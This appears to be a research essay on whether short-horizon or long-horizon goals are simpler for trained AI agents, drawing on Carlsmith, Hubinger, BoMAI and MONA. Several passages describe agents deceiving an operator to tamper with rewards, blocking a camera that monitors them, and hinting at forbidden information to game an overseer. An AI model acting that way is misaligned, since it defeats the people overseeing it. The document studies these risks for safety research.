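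Time makes the present harder to specify for a language model, because the model doesn't necessarily read texts in chronological order. It may read a news report from 2019 straight after one from 2022. The model can use its position in the text as "now" without having to infer it, but Hubinger and colleagues treat the date of each text as something the model has to infer. They also say it is unclear whether a model trained only on text from the past would extend its predictions to future dates correctly.

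Long-term goals need something like a camera too. An agent that wants paperclips has to be able to tell how many paperclips there are in any future it considers, so it needs some rule for whether a bent wire on a distant planet counts. Hubinger and colleagues expect the comparison to depend mostly on which goal has the simpler camera. They suggest that developers could help the predictor by collecting its training data in as straightforward a way as possible. Nobody has measured the length of either kind of camera, so the claim of a tie is a judgement. It may well be right, but it could be off by far more than the few bits needed to specify a sum over time.

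In *Simplicity arguments*, part of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith says he is confused about why next-token prediction error should be much simpler than "reward on the episode", the goal of scoring well in the current stretch of training. A model that understands its training has concepts of both, so either goal needs only a pointer to the relevant concept.

He also estimates how many parameters a concept could take up if the goal had to contain it in full. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the network. Pointing to a concept the network already has should take far fewer. In his toy list of numbered concepts, reward on the episode is number 35,364 and the goal the developers intended is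 number 12,634. These positions are invented, but the first number is only about 1.5 bits longer than the second.

A defender of the prediction goal could answer that a language model computes next-token probabilities on every pass but may rarely need the concept of reward. Prediction error might then be simpler to refer to, if frequently used concepts have shorter names.

### Estimating the length of an imitator

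That idea about names can be turned into a rule for counting. Suppose a network works like a compact program with an interpreter inside it, and the program is made up of calls to functions and concepts in the world model. An efficient program gives short names to whatever it uses often. The cost of referring to x is then roughly

−log2(uses of x ÷ uses of everything)

A concept that accounts for one in a thousand uses takes about 10 bits to specify, and one that accounts for one in a million takes about 20. Each halving of a concept's frequency adds one bit. Frequency here means how often the concept appears in the network's internal program, not how often its name appears in the training text. An even more efficient program would also use context, since a number is likely to follow a plus sign, for instance.

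This makes it possible to compare a myopic imitator with rivals that have long-term goals. One such imitator is a network whose task is to answer as a certain person would. A model of the world detailed enough to be useful must already contain a function that predicts how people respond, because people are a prominent part of the world. The imitator can give this function the situation, some information about the person, and the question, then output the result.

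If a system imitates a person who is thinking decades ahead, it has to model that thinking. The imitator is still myopic provided that long-term consequences don't affect how it selects its own output. It only predicts the person's deliberation, so only the parts of the network that choose between candidate answers have to be myopic.

The comparison needs strong assumptions:

- The network is close to the shortest program that does the job.
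- Early training on general data leaves behind a world model whose functions later training can reuse at no cost.
- Later training picks among all the programs that fit its data perfectly, and favours them only according to their length.
- Running time doesn't matter below some very high limit.

A program that fits the data imperfectly has to store a full correction for each mistake, which adds to its length. If an imitator starts out 20 bits shorter than its rival, a single 21-bit correction makes it longer than the rival.

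A 2022 comparison based on these assumptions usually favoured the myopic imitators among the programs it considered, and two of them did best. One imitates a person, and it sometimes does worse because it can't exploit flaws in how training scores its answers. The other predicts what the training set would contain. It behaves terribly in some new situations, so a simple myopic goal isn't necessarily a desirable one.

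The result is weak evidence about real networks because the deep learning systems of the time didn't fit its assumptions. They seemed to work through many small circuits and by interpolating between examples, more than by running compact programs. A network without internal function calls has no names whose lengths we could compare. The comparison does show that a myopic imitator can have the shortest description in at least one reasonably natural setting, and its method might carry over to more realistic ones.

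If the names of concepts get shorter with use, the length of a goal depends on the training data. On the strongest and most doubtful version of this idea, a concept's name gets one bit shorter each time the number of training examples that require it doubles. A model trained mainly on single questions and answers might then have a short name for "this reply" and a long one for "all future replies", while a model trained to run a company for simulated decades could have the reverse. In that case, there would be no general answer to which time horizon is shorter to specify.

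### Whether a useful target is too long

Prediction error may be short to specify, but people usually want more from an AI system than prediction. A more useful myopic goal would be "say what a wise adviser would say". The clause about time is still short, since the goal concerns only the present reply. The objection is that "a wise adviser" needs an extremely long definition, covering knowledge, judgement, kindness and a sense of what the person asking needs. The few bits saved by not summing over time look irrelevant next to that, and "make paperclips for ever" might be much shorter overall.

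One reply is that the world model already contains the concept. Anyone who has read widely knows roughly what a wise adviser would say, and training on much of what people have written gives a model the same information. The goal can then point to the concept, and if the concept has its own name, this can take fewer bits than spelling out its definition. Suppose a procedure consists of four terms that take 15 bits each, or 60 bits in total. If people have written about the procedure often enough for it to be one of the trillion most notable things in the world model, about 40 bits can identify it. Writing about an idea could therefore reduce the number of bits needed to specify it as a goal.

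The reply works better for some targets than for others. A model has seen many people answer questions, so "what this person would say" is close to something it already computes. It has seen fewer wise advisers, and people disagree about who they are. A pointer to "wise adviser" might lead to the adviser in folk tales who speaks in riddles. Ruling out such readings takes more bits, just as it did to rule out the wrong cameras for the predictor. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about human preferences. Telling a model to satisfy them takes less information than building them into the model in full, but describing where they are in the world model could still take many bits.

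Hubinger and colleagues also describe a way to avoid much of this complexity. If a user asks a predictive model to continue a wise adviser's speech, the description of the adviser is part of the input, and the model's goal can still be just to predict the next token. If developers instead train the model always to respond like the adviser, the network itself has to contain the description. They warn that this description could be longer than a simple long-term goal. Like a "now" supplied from outside, the prompt saves bits by providing information that the goal would otherwise have to specify.

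Goals with a longer horizon can also use a pointer to the adviser, though. "Say what a wise adviser would say" and "bring it about that people hear what a wise adviser would say, as often as possible and at any time" both refer to the same concept, so they differ in length only by the words about time and about bringing things about. The objection is stronger when the two goals have different targets, such as wise advice now and paperclips forever, but then most of the difference in length may come from the targets. If the goals don't have to be useful, a myopic goal could also have a simpler target, such as "output zero", and it would be hard to find a shorter goal of any kind.

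## What "until the end of the episode" refers to

The goal of doing well until the episode ends falls between a goal that covers only the present act and one that covers the whole future. Its description seems short only if the episode has one obvious endpoint. In a trained system, the designer's idea of the episode, the period that training responds to, and the time limit in the agent's own goal can all differ.

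### Two concepts of an episode

Carlsmith distinguishes between two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is any stretch that a designer finds natural to treat as a unit and reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Training repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters that should raise its reward, and the "incentivized episode" is the period after an action in which the action's consequences can influence those changes. Training penalises an agent for neglecting consequences within this period, but puts no direct pressure on it to care about later ones.

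If training starts on 1 January and finishes on 1 July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because training can't change the network in response to anything that happens after 1 July. The episode could be much shorter, but designers can't shorten it just by calling some unit an episode.

Carlsmith gives a case where the two concepts come apart. Each day counts as one intuitive episode, and the agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. Its reward for the day depends on what happened the day before:

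| | Yesterday's agent gave | Yesterday's agent took |
|---|---|---|
| Give today | 10 | 0 |
| Take today | 11 | 1 |

Taking always earns 1 point more than giving on the same day. But an agent that always gives earns 10 points a day from the second day on, while one that always takes earns 1.

Carlsmith cites experiments from 2020 in which Krueger and colleagues trained simple agents on a problem like this. Agents trained with policy gradients, a standard method, learned to take. Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that the method reinforces whichever action earns more from a given starting point, but not the earlier behaviour that led to a good starting point. So the incentivized episode is a single day.

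Q-learning, another standard method, estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. Krueger and colleagues set it to ignore rewards on later days, yet some of their agents learned to give almost 90% of the time. This can happen because the method in effect attributes the reward from yesterday's gift to today's action. Suppose an agent has been giving for a while and its average reward for giving is near 10. If it tries taking, it gets 11, so taking looks better. But if it takes again the next day, it gets only 1, so its average for taking falls and it goes back to giving. Agents don't learn to give at every setting, and Carlsmith thinks the researchers had to start with a low estimate for taking.

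Selecting among trained agents can also lengthen the incentivized episode. Suppose developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each, then keep whichever does best in the last game. This favours any agent that can sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one, even if the training within each game is based only on that game. Carlsmith expects such selection to have a weaker effect than the changes training makes directly to the network, though this depends on the details.

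The definition is harder to apply when a supervisor rewards an action for its predicted effects. If a company rewards a model today for decisions that look likely to raise profits in ten years, training may favour a ten-year goal even though no update responds to anything that happens in year ten. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith leaves such predictions out of the definition, so he counts the ten-year goal as a beyond-episode goal.

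"Until the end of this game" probably takes less information to specify than "until consequences stop affecting my training". Any chess player recognises the end of a game, but the agent may not know when consequences stop affecting its training, and Carlsmith himself finds that point hard to define precisely. If a learned goal has a boundary, it seems more likely to be an event the agent recognises from its own experience, which needn't coincide with the end of the incentivized episode.

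### Model time and calendar time

The incentivized episode is a stretch of calendar time, but an agent may keep track of time in other units. Carlsmith calls these "model time" and suggests steps in a simulation, tokens sent and received, or passes through the network. The ratio of model time to calendar time changes when developers pause training or change a simulation's speed, or when a user takes a long break before replying. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) contrasts a user who types slowly while thinking, and so produces few tokens over a long period, with one who pastes in a long passage at once. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) says that a language model in ordinary use "observes tokens, not elapsed time".

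The same task can also use different clocks. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) tests models on interactive problems in several settings. In one, the environment keeps moving while the model computes. In another, it pauses until the model finishes. In a third, it advances by a fixed amount for each token the model generates. If 100 tokens correspond to one simulated second, a model that generates 300 tokens before it acts will be three simulated seconds late, however fast the hardware is.

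Some language models handle turn limits much better than time limits. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job offer. With a limit of five to nine turns, agents running GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. With a limit of four to six minutes, stated once at the start, they reached a deal in 4%. Telling them the remaining time at every turn raised this to 32%.

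A turn limit also removes the need to judge how long each message will take, so the comparison isn't exact. A repeated reminder to hurry, with no numbers in it, worked better than the countdown, so the lack of a clock wasn't the only problem. The countdown's effect also varied between models, raising GPT-4.1 from 45% to 72% but making almost no difference to Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. These experiments measure how well a model works to a deadline in its instructions, which is only indirect evidence about the units a learned goal would use. Still, turns and tokens seem more natural candidates than seconds for a model without a clock.

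### A limit of 100 clicks

Carlsmith imagines an assistant that learns to finish its tasks within 100 clicks because that is all training allows. Suppose it trains in a simulated shop where it has to get paperclips. Each click takes one second, and the shop is frozen between clicks. A company then deploys the assistant in a purchasing department where every click waits a week for a manager's approval. In training, 100 clicks took less than two minutes, but now they take almost two years. The limit is still "100 clicks" and takes no more bits to write down, but it covers about 600,000 times as much calendar time.

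This can change what the agent has reason to do. For example, one click might buy either a single paperclip or a machine that makes one every five minutes. In training, a machine bought with the first click produces nothing before the clicks run out. In the purchasing department, it makes 2,016 paperclips a week and almost 200,000 by the hundredth click. The agent now has a reason to buy machines that it didn't have in training, although its goal hasn't changed.

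The agent's horizon in deployment also depends on what exactly the limit applies to. Training wouldn't distinguish between these goals:

| Paperclips that count | Horizon in training | Horizon in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| those made within 100 seconds | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
| those made before the hundredth click | about 100 seconds | about two years, or endless if the agent stops at 99 clicks |
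| those made at any time, using at most 100 clicks | about 100 seconds, when the simulation ends | endless |

If the limit is in seconds, the agent can't achieve anything in the purchasing department, because time runs out before the first approval. If the limit is the hundredth click, the agent can buy machines and then never make that click, so that every paperclip they ever produce will count. Stopping early gains nothing in training because the shop is frozen between clicks. The agent may therefore be able to postpone a deadline set in model time, but it can't postpone a date. The last goal limits only what the agent does, not which consequences it cares about.

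Carlsmith thinks the mismatch between model time and calendar time makes beyond-episode goals more likely. To stay within the episode, a goal has to stay within a certain stretch of calendar time, and a limit in some other unit may extend past it. The purchasing department is an example of this, but a mismatch can also shorten the horizon. If human testers took a day to answer each message in training and software answers within a second in deployment, a limit of 100 messages shrinks from over three months to under two minutes.

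So the mismatch alone implies only that the horizon is likely to be wrong, not that it is too long. But developers want simulations to run fast, while the people and institutions an agent deals with after deployment are often slow, and this is a reason to expect a horizon that is too long. Still, a goal that reaches two years past the episode gives an agent much less reason to accumulate resources than one that never ends. Carlsmith's view seems right about goals that run somewhat past the episode, but it supports endless goals mainly where the agent can postpone the limit, or where the limit applied only to its actions.

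### Boxed Myopic AI

A designer can avoid translating between clocks by making a physical event end the episode. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, give the fullest formal treatment of this idea. Their agent, Boxed Myopic AI or BoMAI, is a theoretical relative of AIXI and needs far too much computation to run. Each episode has m steps, and each step brings a reward between 0 and 1. At step j of episode i, the agent maximises the expected value of

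r(i, j) + r(i, j + 1) + … + r(i, m − 1)

where steps are numbered from 0, so m − 1 is the last step of the episode. Rewards in later episodes don't appear in the sum.

The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the agent's text on a screen and types back replies and rewards. No information can leave while the door is closed. If someone presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. If 40 steps remain, each worth at most 1 point, the agent loses up to 40 points. It may therefore have a reason to keep the operator in the room, but any influence it gains over the outside world comes too late to raise its reward for the episode.

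It matters little whether the operator takes a second or an hour over each reply, because nothing outside can affect the reward before the door opens. The formula counts steps, as the shopping assistant counted clicks, but here a slow step doesn't give the agent time to profit from a machine outside.

This only works if the agent believes that its rewards are final once the door opens. Cohen and colleagues point out that the rewards are stored in computer memory, which someone could alter later. The agent might consider two world models, one in which its reward is what the operator typed and another in which its reward is whatever the memory ends up containing. Both fit all of the agent's experience if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But under the second model, the agent has a reason to trick the operator into starting some process outside that will eventually change the stored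 reward. Its objective still covers only one episode, but events long after that episode now determine the reward.

Cohen and colleagues try to rule out such models through the agent's prior. Each world model is a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of memory cells during one. Each extra cell multiplies the model's prior weight by beta, a number between 0 and 1. If beta is 1/2, an extra cell lowers the weight as much as an extra bit does under a simplicity prior. A model of the room can leave the outside world frozen during the episode and update it afterwards. If today's reward depends on what happens after the door opens, the program must use its limited memory to compute those events before it outputs the reward.

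The safety result rests on what they call the Space Requirements Assumption. It uses the following terms:

- A world model is "benign" if the rewards it predicts for an episode correspond to some feature of the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode.
- A world model is accurate to within epsilon if its probabilities for everything that will happen under the agent's actual policy differ from the true ones by at most epsilon.

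The theorem assumes that, for small enough epsilon, any model that is this accurate but not benign uses more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does. It states that as beta approaches 0, the probability that the agent's world model is benign in every episode after some point approaches 1.

The proof combines the assumption with two other results. With a small enough beta, the agent very probably ends up using only models that need no more memory than a perfect one. Its chosen model also becomes as accurate as we like. If the agent kept returning to models that weren't benign, those models would be accurate and so, by the assumption, would need more memory than a perfect one, which contradicts the first result. The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes this takes, and it gives no guarantee about the agent's behaviour before then.

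There is little evidence for the assumption so far. For each of ten standard control tasks, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, took the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median, measured by its widest layer. Tasks with more variables tended to need wider networks. A pendulum task with 3 variables needed a width of 8, and a walking robot with 24 needed 400. But a harder version of the walking task, also with 24 variables, needed 1,600, so the number of variables is only a rough measure of what a model has to represent. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter. They suggest comparing environments where one strictly contains the other, which is closer to what the assumption says.

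An earlier version of the argument used a "No Grue Assumption" instead. The name recalls Goodman's riddle. Like the hypothesis "all emeralds are always grue", the tampering model fits everything observed so far. According to a February 2020 edit to the forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the No Grue Assumption is obsolete and the argument now depends on the Space Requirements Assumption. The 2019 and 2021 papers both use the newer assumption.

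BoMAI's objective is short because much of what limits it is elsewhere in the design. A comment on Carlsmith's account of episodes suggests defining an episode as everything on a causal path from an action to its reward, which gives it boundaries in space as well as time. BoMAI's walls and door keep that region small. If the same agent ran on a computer with an internet connection, it could affect the outside world during the episode and perhaps take control of its own rewards, even though its formula would be the same.

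### Goals that fit inside an episode without mentioning it

A goal with no time limit can look episodic if the agent always finishes before the episode ends. An agent that wants every coin in a maze, and always collects them before the maze resets, behaves just like one that wants as many coins as possible before the reset. The two can behave differently if one coin is behind a locked door and can't be reached before the reset. Only the agent that wants every coin then has a reason to leave a message asking someone to unlock the door later.

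Other goals are limited to the episode without being defined by it. Carlsmith calls a goal "within-episode" if, in practice, the agent doesn't care about what its actions cause after the episode ends. The goal of giving an honest reply qualifies if the model finishes the reply before the episode ends, and the goal stays the same even if a user waits a week before answering.

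## Moving complexity between the horizon, the reward and the policy

Rewards, like episodes, can make agents with different horizons behave alike. An agent that ignores everything after its present action can make the same choices as one that plans far ahead, if we give it a suitable reward. We may then need the bits we save by shortening the objective's horizon to specify its reward.

### Long-run values as one-step rewards

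Suppose an agent builds a paperclip factory in stages, moving along a chain of five states. In states 1 to 4 it can continue to the next state or quit. Quitting yields 10 paperclips and ends the task. Continuing yields nothing until the move from state 4 to state 5, which yields 100 paperclips and also ends the task.

With gamma = 0, the agent quits in state 1, because 10 paperclips are better than none. With gamma = 0.9, it compares long-run values. The long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow if the agent acts optimally afterwards. We can find these values by working backwards. Continuing is worth 100 in state 4, so it is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 in state 3, and so on.

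| State | Reward for continuing | Reward for quitting | Long-run value of continuing | Long-run value of quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 72.9 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 81 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

A second agent could have the last two columns as its reward and a gamma of 0. In state 1 it would continue, because 72.9 is greater than 10. It would make the same choice as the far-sighted agent in every state, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching them.

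Their objectives may still differ in length. The myopic one has to include either a table of long-run values or a procedure for calculating them. The procedure would need the original payoffs, the discount factor and an instruction to add up rewards over time, all of which a myopic objective was supposed to leave out. Sometimes, however, a simpler reward works. In this chain, "1 point for continuing, 0 for quitting" produces the same behaviour and is probably shorter than either objective.

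The two agents can also behave differently if the environment changes. If the final payoff drops from 100 paperclips to 5, a far-sighted agent that knows this quits at once and takes its 10. An agent with a stored table continues to the end and gets 5. An agent that recalculates the long-run values from its world model would also quit, but its one-step reward would then include the whole long-run calculation.

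### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add bonus rewards to help an agent learn faster, a practice called shaping. A badly chosen bonus can change what the agent learns to do. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a presentation of a well-known paper on shaping, describes an agent riding a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

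The paper itself offers a way to avoid this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, they add this bonus to its reward:

gamma × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potentials cancel over a whole run. The first move adds the second state's potential, weighted by gamma, the next move subtracts it with the same weight, and so on. If the final state has a potential of zero, only the starting state's potential is left, and the agent can't change where it started. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus can change the best policy in some environment. A particular task may allow other changes that don't affect the best policy, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*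 (2022) characterises all of them.

Klassen points out that if each state's potential is its long-run value under the best policy, an agent with the adjusted reward behaves the same way whatever its horizon. In the chain, the potentials are 72.9, 81, 90 and 100, and 0 once the task has ended. The adjusted reward for continuing is then 0 in every state, while for quitting it is −62.9, −71, −80 or −90. An agent that always continues gets a total of 0, and no policy can do better. This remains true if we keep these adjusted rewards and change gamma to any other value from 0 to 1.

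Information about the long run can also be stored in the learner's initial value estimates instead of the reward. Many learning algorithms start with an estimate of each action's value and improve it with experience. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial estimates come from the potentials makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the shaping bonus. The reward can therefore stay as short as before, with the extra bits in the initial estimates.

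### An overseer who looks ahead

Some safety researchers want to put the long-run part of an objective where people can inspect it. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent to maximise only the reward for its next action, which is equivalent to setting gamma to 0. The reward includes an overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be later. They prove that if this approval equals the true expected value of acting optimally from the next state on, the myopic agent's policy is optimal over the full horizon. This generalises the calculation from the chain. With a human overseer, the agent should learn only long-term plans that make sense to the overseer.

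One of their experiments takes place on a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step, with at most 50 steps per episode. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps over which the agent optimised, from 1 to 50. At 1 step, with accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box as intended. At longer horizons it became more likely to block the camera. Without any approval, it needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. They also made the boxes partly see-through, so that the agent needed up to three to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent started blocking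 it.

The one-step objective worked because the researchers had already solved the long-run problem. They calculated the approval from the long-run values of the best policy for a different reward, which gave 1 point for the first box and took away 1 for each further box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up, tests five ways of constructing the approval. Agents with learned approval didn't optimise enough, although they trained for fewer steps than the million or so in the original experiment.

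How far-sighted a MONA agent is in practice depends on what the overseer's approval contains. If the overseer played out each episode, observed the final reward and did the same calculation as ordinary reinforcement learning, MONA would be equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. Another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments illustrates a milder version, in which a language model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. In their artificial data, the applicant's nationality always predicts the correct decision, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average a reward of at most 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

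With ordinary training, the agent exceeded this limit by hinting at the nationality through the tone of its summary. With MONA, it scored about 0.4. But when the researchers changed only the source of the approval, basing it on the decision a frozen model made after reading the summary, the hints came back, even though the agent was still optimising one step at a time.

### Holding the reward fixed

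If we can choose the reward freely, there is little point in asking which horizon has the shorter objective. Take any policy, and suppose the agent has an accurate world model and a program can compute the best policy for any reward.

1. Give the agent 1 point for the action that the policy recommends and 0 for anything else. The policy is now the best one under every horizon. This reward is longer than the policy's own description by only a fixed amount.
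2. Conversely, take any reward and discount factor for which the policy is the only best one. A planning program can work out the policy from them, so the policy's description is at most as long as the reward, the discount factor and the planner together.

Together, the two steps show that the shortest reward that makes a myopic agent follow the policy is longer than the shortest one for a far-sighted agent by at most the length of a discount factor and some fixed code. The same limit applies in the other direction. The fixed code might be hundreds of bits long, enough to hide a difference of a few bits, but nothing in the argument suggests that it favours either horizon.

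To compare horizons, then, we have to hold the reward fixed, for example at "paperclips made in this step", and count only what the horizon adds. Most of the comparisons so far have done this. It is a fair way to measure the length of a time clause, but the choice of reward still matters. Whether the agent finishes the factory depends on the discount factor if the reward is paperclips, but not if it is the adjusted reward from the chain. The short reward "1 point for continuing" also makes the horizon irrelevant, so the effect isn't limited to rewards as complex as the adjusted one. That one could be called artificial, since it contains the results of planning and would be enormous for a real factory.

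A more serious problem is that two goals with the same reward but different horizons usually lead to different behaviour. If we know that an agent finishes its factories, it can't be a myopic paperclip maker, which would have quit in state 1. It could still be a far-sighted paperclip maker, or a myopic agent with some other reward, such as one for continuing to build. Those two goals differ in both reward and horizon, and the difference in description length between their rewards could easily be much larger than the few bits for the horizon. So once we know how an agent behaves, comparing horizons with the reward held fixed can't settle which goal is more likely.

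### Counting policies instead of goals

A system could also store a policy directly, without any explicit goal. We can then ask how much the horizon affects the complexity of the policy. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, fix the states, actions and rewards of a problem and let everything about how actions lead from one state to another vary. For each gamma, they count the policies that are optimal under at least one such set of rules. They prove the following:

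- At gamma = 0 there is exactly one such policy, provided that each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward.
- Raising gamma never removes a policy from the set.
- For some gamma below 1, the set contains at least A^(S − 2) policies, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. (This assumes that the highest available reward isn't the same in every state.)

With 10 states and 2 actions, the set grows from 1 policy to at least 256, out of 1,024 possible ones.

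The first result holds because a myopic agent ignores where its actions lead. For the second, suppose a policy is optimal at gamma = 0.9. We can slow the world down so that the agent has a 91% chance of staying where it is at each step. The same policy is then optimal at gamma = 0.99, because the longer horizon exactly compensates for the slower world. For the third, suppose we freely choose the policy's actions in all but two states. We can then construct a world where following the policy leads to the best state forever and any deviation leads to a worse one forever. If gamma is close enough to 1, that difference outweighs any immediate reward.

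This favours short horizons under a different measure of simplicity. Once we know the reward, specifying the myopic policy takes no further bits, whereas picking one policy out of 256 takes 8. With a longer horizon, a policy can depend more on details of the environment, and an agent with limited data can more easily get those details wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. They scored every policy at gamma = 0.99, but the agent had to estimate how the world worked from 5 to 50 short sample runs. On average, the best gamma for planning was about 0.4 to 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data.

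If the agent's model is accurate, planning over the full horizon is always at least as good as planning over a shorter one. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari investigate how the loss from planning less far ahead depends on the structure of the problem. This loss doesn't always shrink as the horizon grows. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent earns 91 if it looks one step ahead but −91 if it looks two steps ahead.

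The theorem about the number of policies also relies on a fixed reward. Jiang and colleagues note that if the reward could change along with the environment's rules, every policy could be optimal at every gamma. An agent that plans doesn't need to store those 8 bits separately, since it can work out the policy from its world model. The theorem is therefore a better argument for short horizons in systems that learn habits than in systems that plan.

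### Policies and the time remaining

A policy can also be long because it refers to time. In an unchanging environment, it usually has to do so if there is a deadline, but not if the horizon is endless and discounted. In the chain, the policy for gamma = 0.9 is just "continue". An undiscounted agent with a deadline should continue only if it has enough steps left to reach state 5, so its policy is "continue if the state number plus the number of steps left is at least 5, otherwise quit".

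In larger problems the difference can be much bigger. The standard method of planning for a deadline calculates a separate set of values for each number of steps remaining. With 10 states, 2 actions and 50 steps, the resulting policy can contain up to 500 yes-or-no choices, compared with 10 for a policy that ignores time. As in the chain, a rule much shorter than the full table may exist, so 500 bits is only an upper limit.

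A strictly myopic policy doesn't need a clock either, so if we judge objectives by the length of their policies, the myopic objective is the simplest, at least for a fixed reward. But shortening the horizon doesn't always simplify the policy, because a discounted infinite-horizon objective can easily have a shorter policy than one with a deadline fifty steps away.

### Easy to state, hard to compute

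An objective that takes few bits to write down may still be very hard to act on. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) cite known results that planning is "P-complete" for both finite and infinite horizons if the agent can see the full state of its environment. Programs can solve such problems in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, so neither kind of horizon has a clear advantage.

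The gap is much wider when part of the state is hidden, as it is for a poker player who can't see the other hands. With a finite horizon, deciding whether any policy achieves a given expected score is PSPACE-complete, which means a program can do it with a moderate amount of memory but probably needs exponential time. An infinite horizon shortens the objective by removing the deadline, but it makes exact planning undecidable, which means no program gives the right answer in every case.

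Discounting lets an agent get close to the best possible score, because it can ignore everything after some step and lose very little. Leike and Hutter use such a cut-off to prove that, in a known environment with computable rules, a program can get as close to that score as we like. An undiscounted endless sum has no such cut-off, because the rewards still to come could always outweigh those already counted. A rough choice of gamma takes about six extra bits to specify and gives the agent an objective it can at least approximate.

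AIXI is harder to compute because it has to learn its environment. No version of it is computable, whatever its horizon. At best, it is "computable in the limit", which means a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, though we may never know when it has. The table compares agents that aim to get within a small margin of the best score.

| Agent | Fixed lifetime | Endless discounted future |
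|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment | computable | computable |
| AIXI, counting only futures that never end | computable in the limit | not computable even in the limit, for some reference languages |
| AIXI, counting all rewards | computable in the limit | computable in the limit |

The middle row is Hutter's original definition, under which the agent ignores any future that ends. If it must choose between a reward of 1 after which the world ends and a tiny reward after which the world continues forever with no further rewards, it chooses the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter change the definition to count all rewards, which puts the infinite horizon in the same class as the finite one. So for AIXI, the extra difficulty came from requiring that the world never end, not from the infinite horizon itself.

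### Penalising running time

The simplicity prior does not depend on how long a program runs. A prior can penalise both length and running time, and Leonid Levin proposed a well-known penalty that adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Doubling the running time then increases the penalty by as much as one extra bit of length.

Under this rule, the ranking of horizons depends on how the agent plans. If it has two actions and tries every possible sequence, each further step of look-ahead doubles the work and adds one bit, so looking 20 steps ahead adds 19 bits compared with looking one step ahead. If it instead updates the value of every state once per step of look-ahead, the work grows in proportion to the horizon, and looking 20 steps ahead rather than one adds only about 4 bits. For an infinite discounted sum in a small problem, the agent can solve a set of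 equations directly, and the time doesn't have to depend on the horizon.

Suppose a longer-horizon goal has a description six bits shorter than a shorter-horizon one. If the agent tries every action sequence, six more steps of look-ahead cancel that advantage. If it updates values state by state, the horizon has to be 64 times as long to cancel it. An undiscounted infinite-horizon goal gets an infinite penalty unless the agent finds a shortcut, because a search through all its consequences never finishes.

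*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* describes search as a way to reduce description length by using more time. For example, a program that searches for the right answers is shorter than a table of them, but slower to use. The post compares two agents that both score well in training. One stores a rule for working out what its training rewards. The other has a simpler goal of its own, but must work out again in each episode that serving the training objective will help it later. A simplicity prior alone favours the agent with the simpler goal, but a strong enough penalty on running time favours the one with the stored rule. The author expects storage to be more efficient than search in most cases, because searching for a fact means considering several wrong candidates, but calls this intuition vague.

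It isn't clear that training penalises running time in this way. A neural network usually runs for a fixed number of layers, so it takes the same time whatever it computes, and training can't directly reward it for finishing early. The limit comes mainly from developers, who have a finite budget and can choose how long the model can think. In a passage the post quotes, Hubinger objects that selecting strongly for speed would mean choosing the smallest network that fits the data, and that such networks tend to perform badly on new cases.

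The penalty also gets weaker if an agent can save its results. According to the post, an agent with a memory that lasts across episodes can amortize its computation over all of them. A far-sighted agent could then calculate its long-run values once, store them in a table, and choose its actions as quickly as a myopic agent from then on.

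## Which time horizon training selects

Under a simplicity prior, a goal whose description is six bits shorter than another's is 64 times as likely. But developers train networks by gradient descent rather than drawing them from a simplicity prior. Gradient descent starts with random parameters and repeatedly makes the tiny change that would most improve the score on the current batch of training data. Whether a short clause about time affects which goal the network learns depends on how strongly gradient descent favours simplicity, and on whether tiny improvements can lead from one horizon to another.

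### Hubinger's three-part comparison

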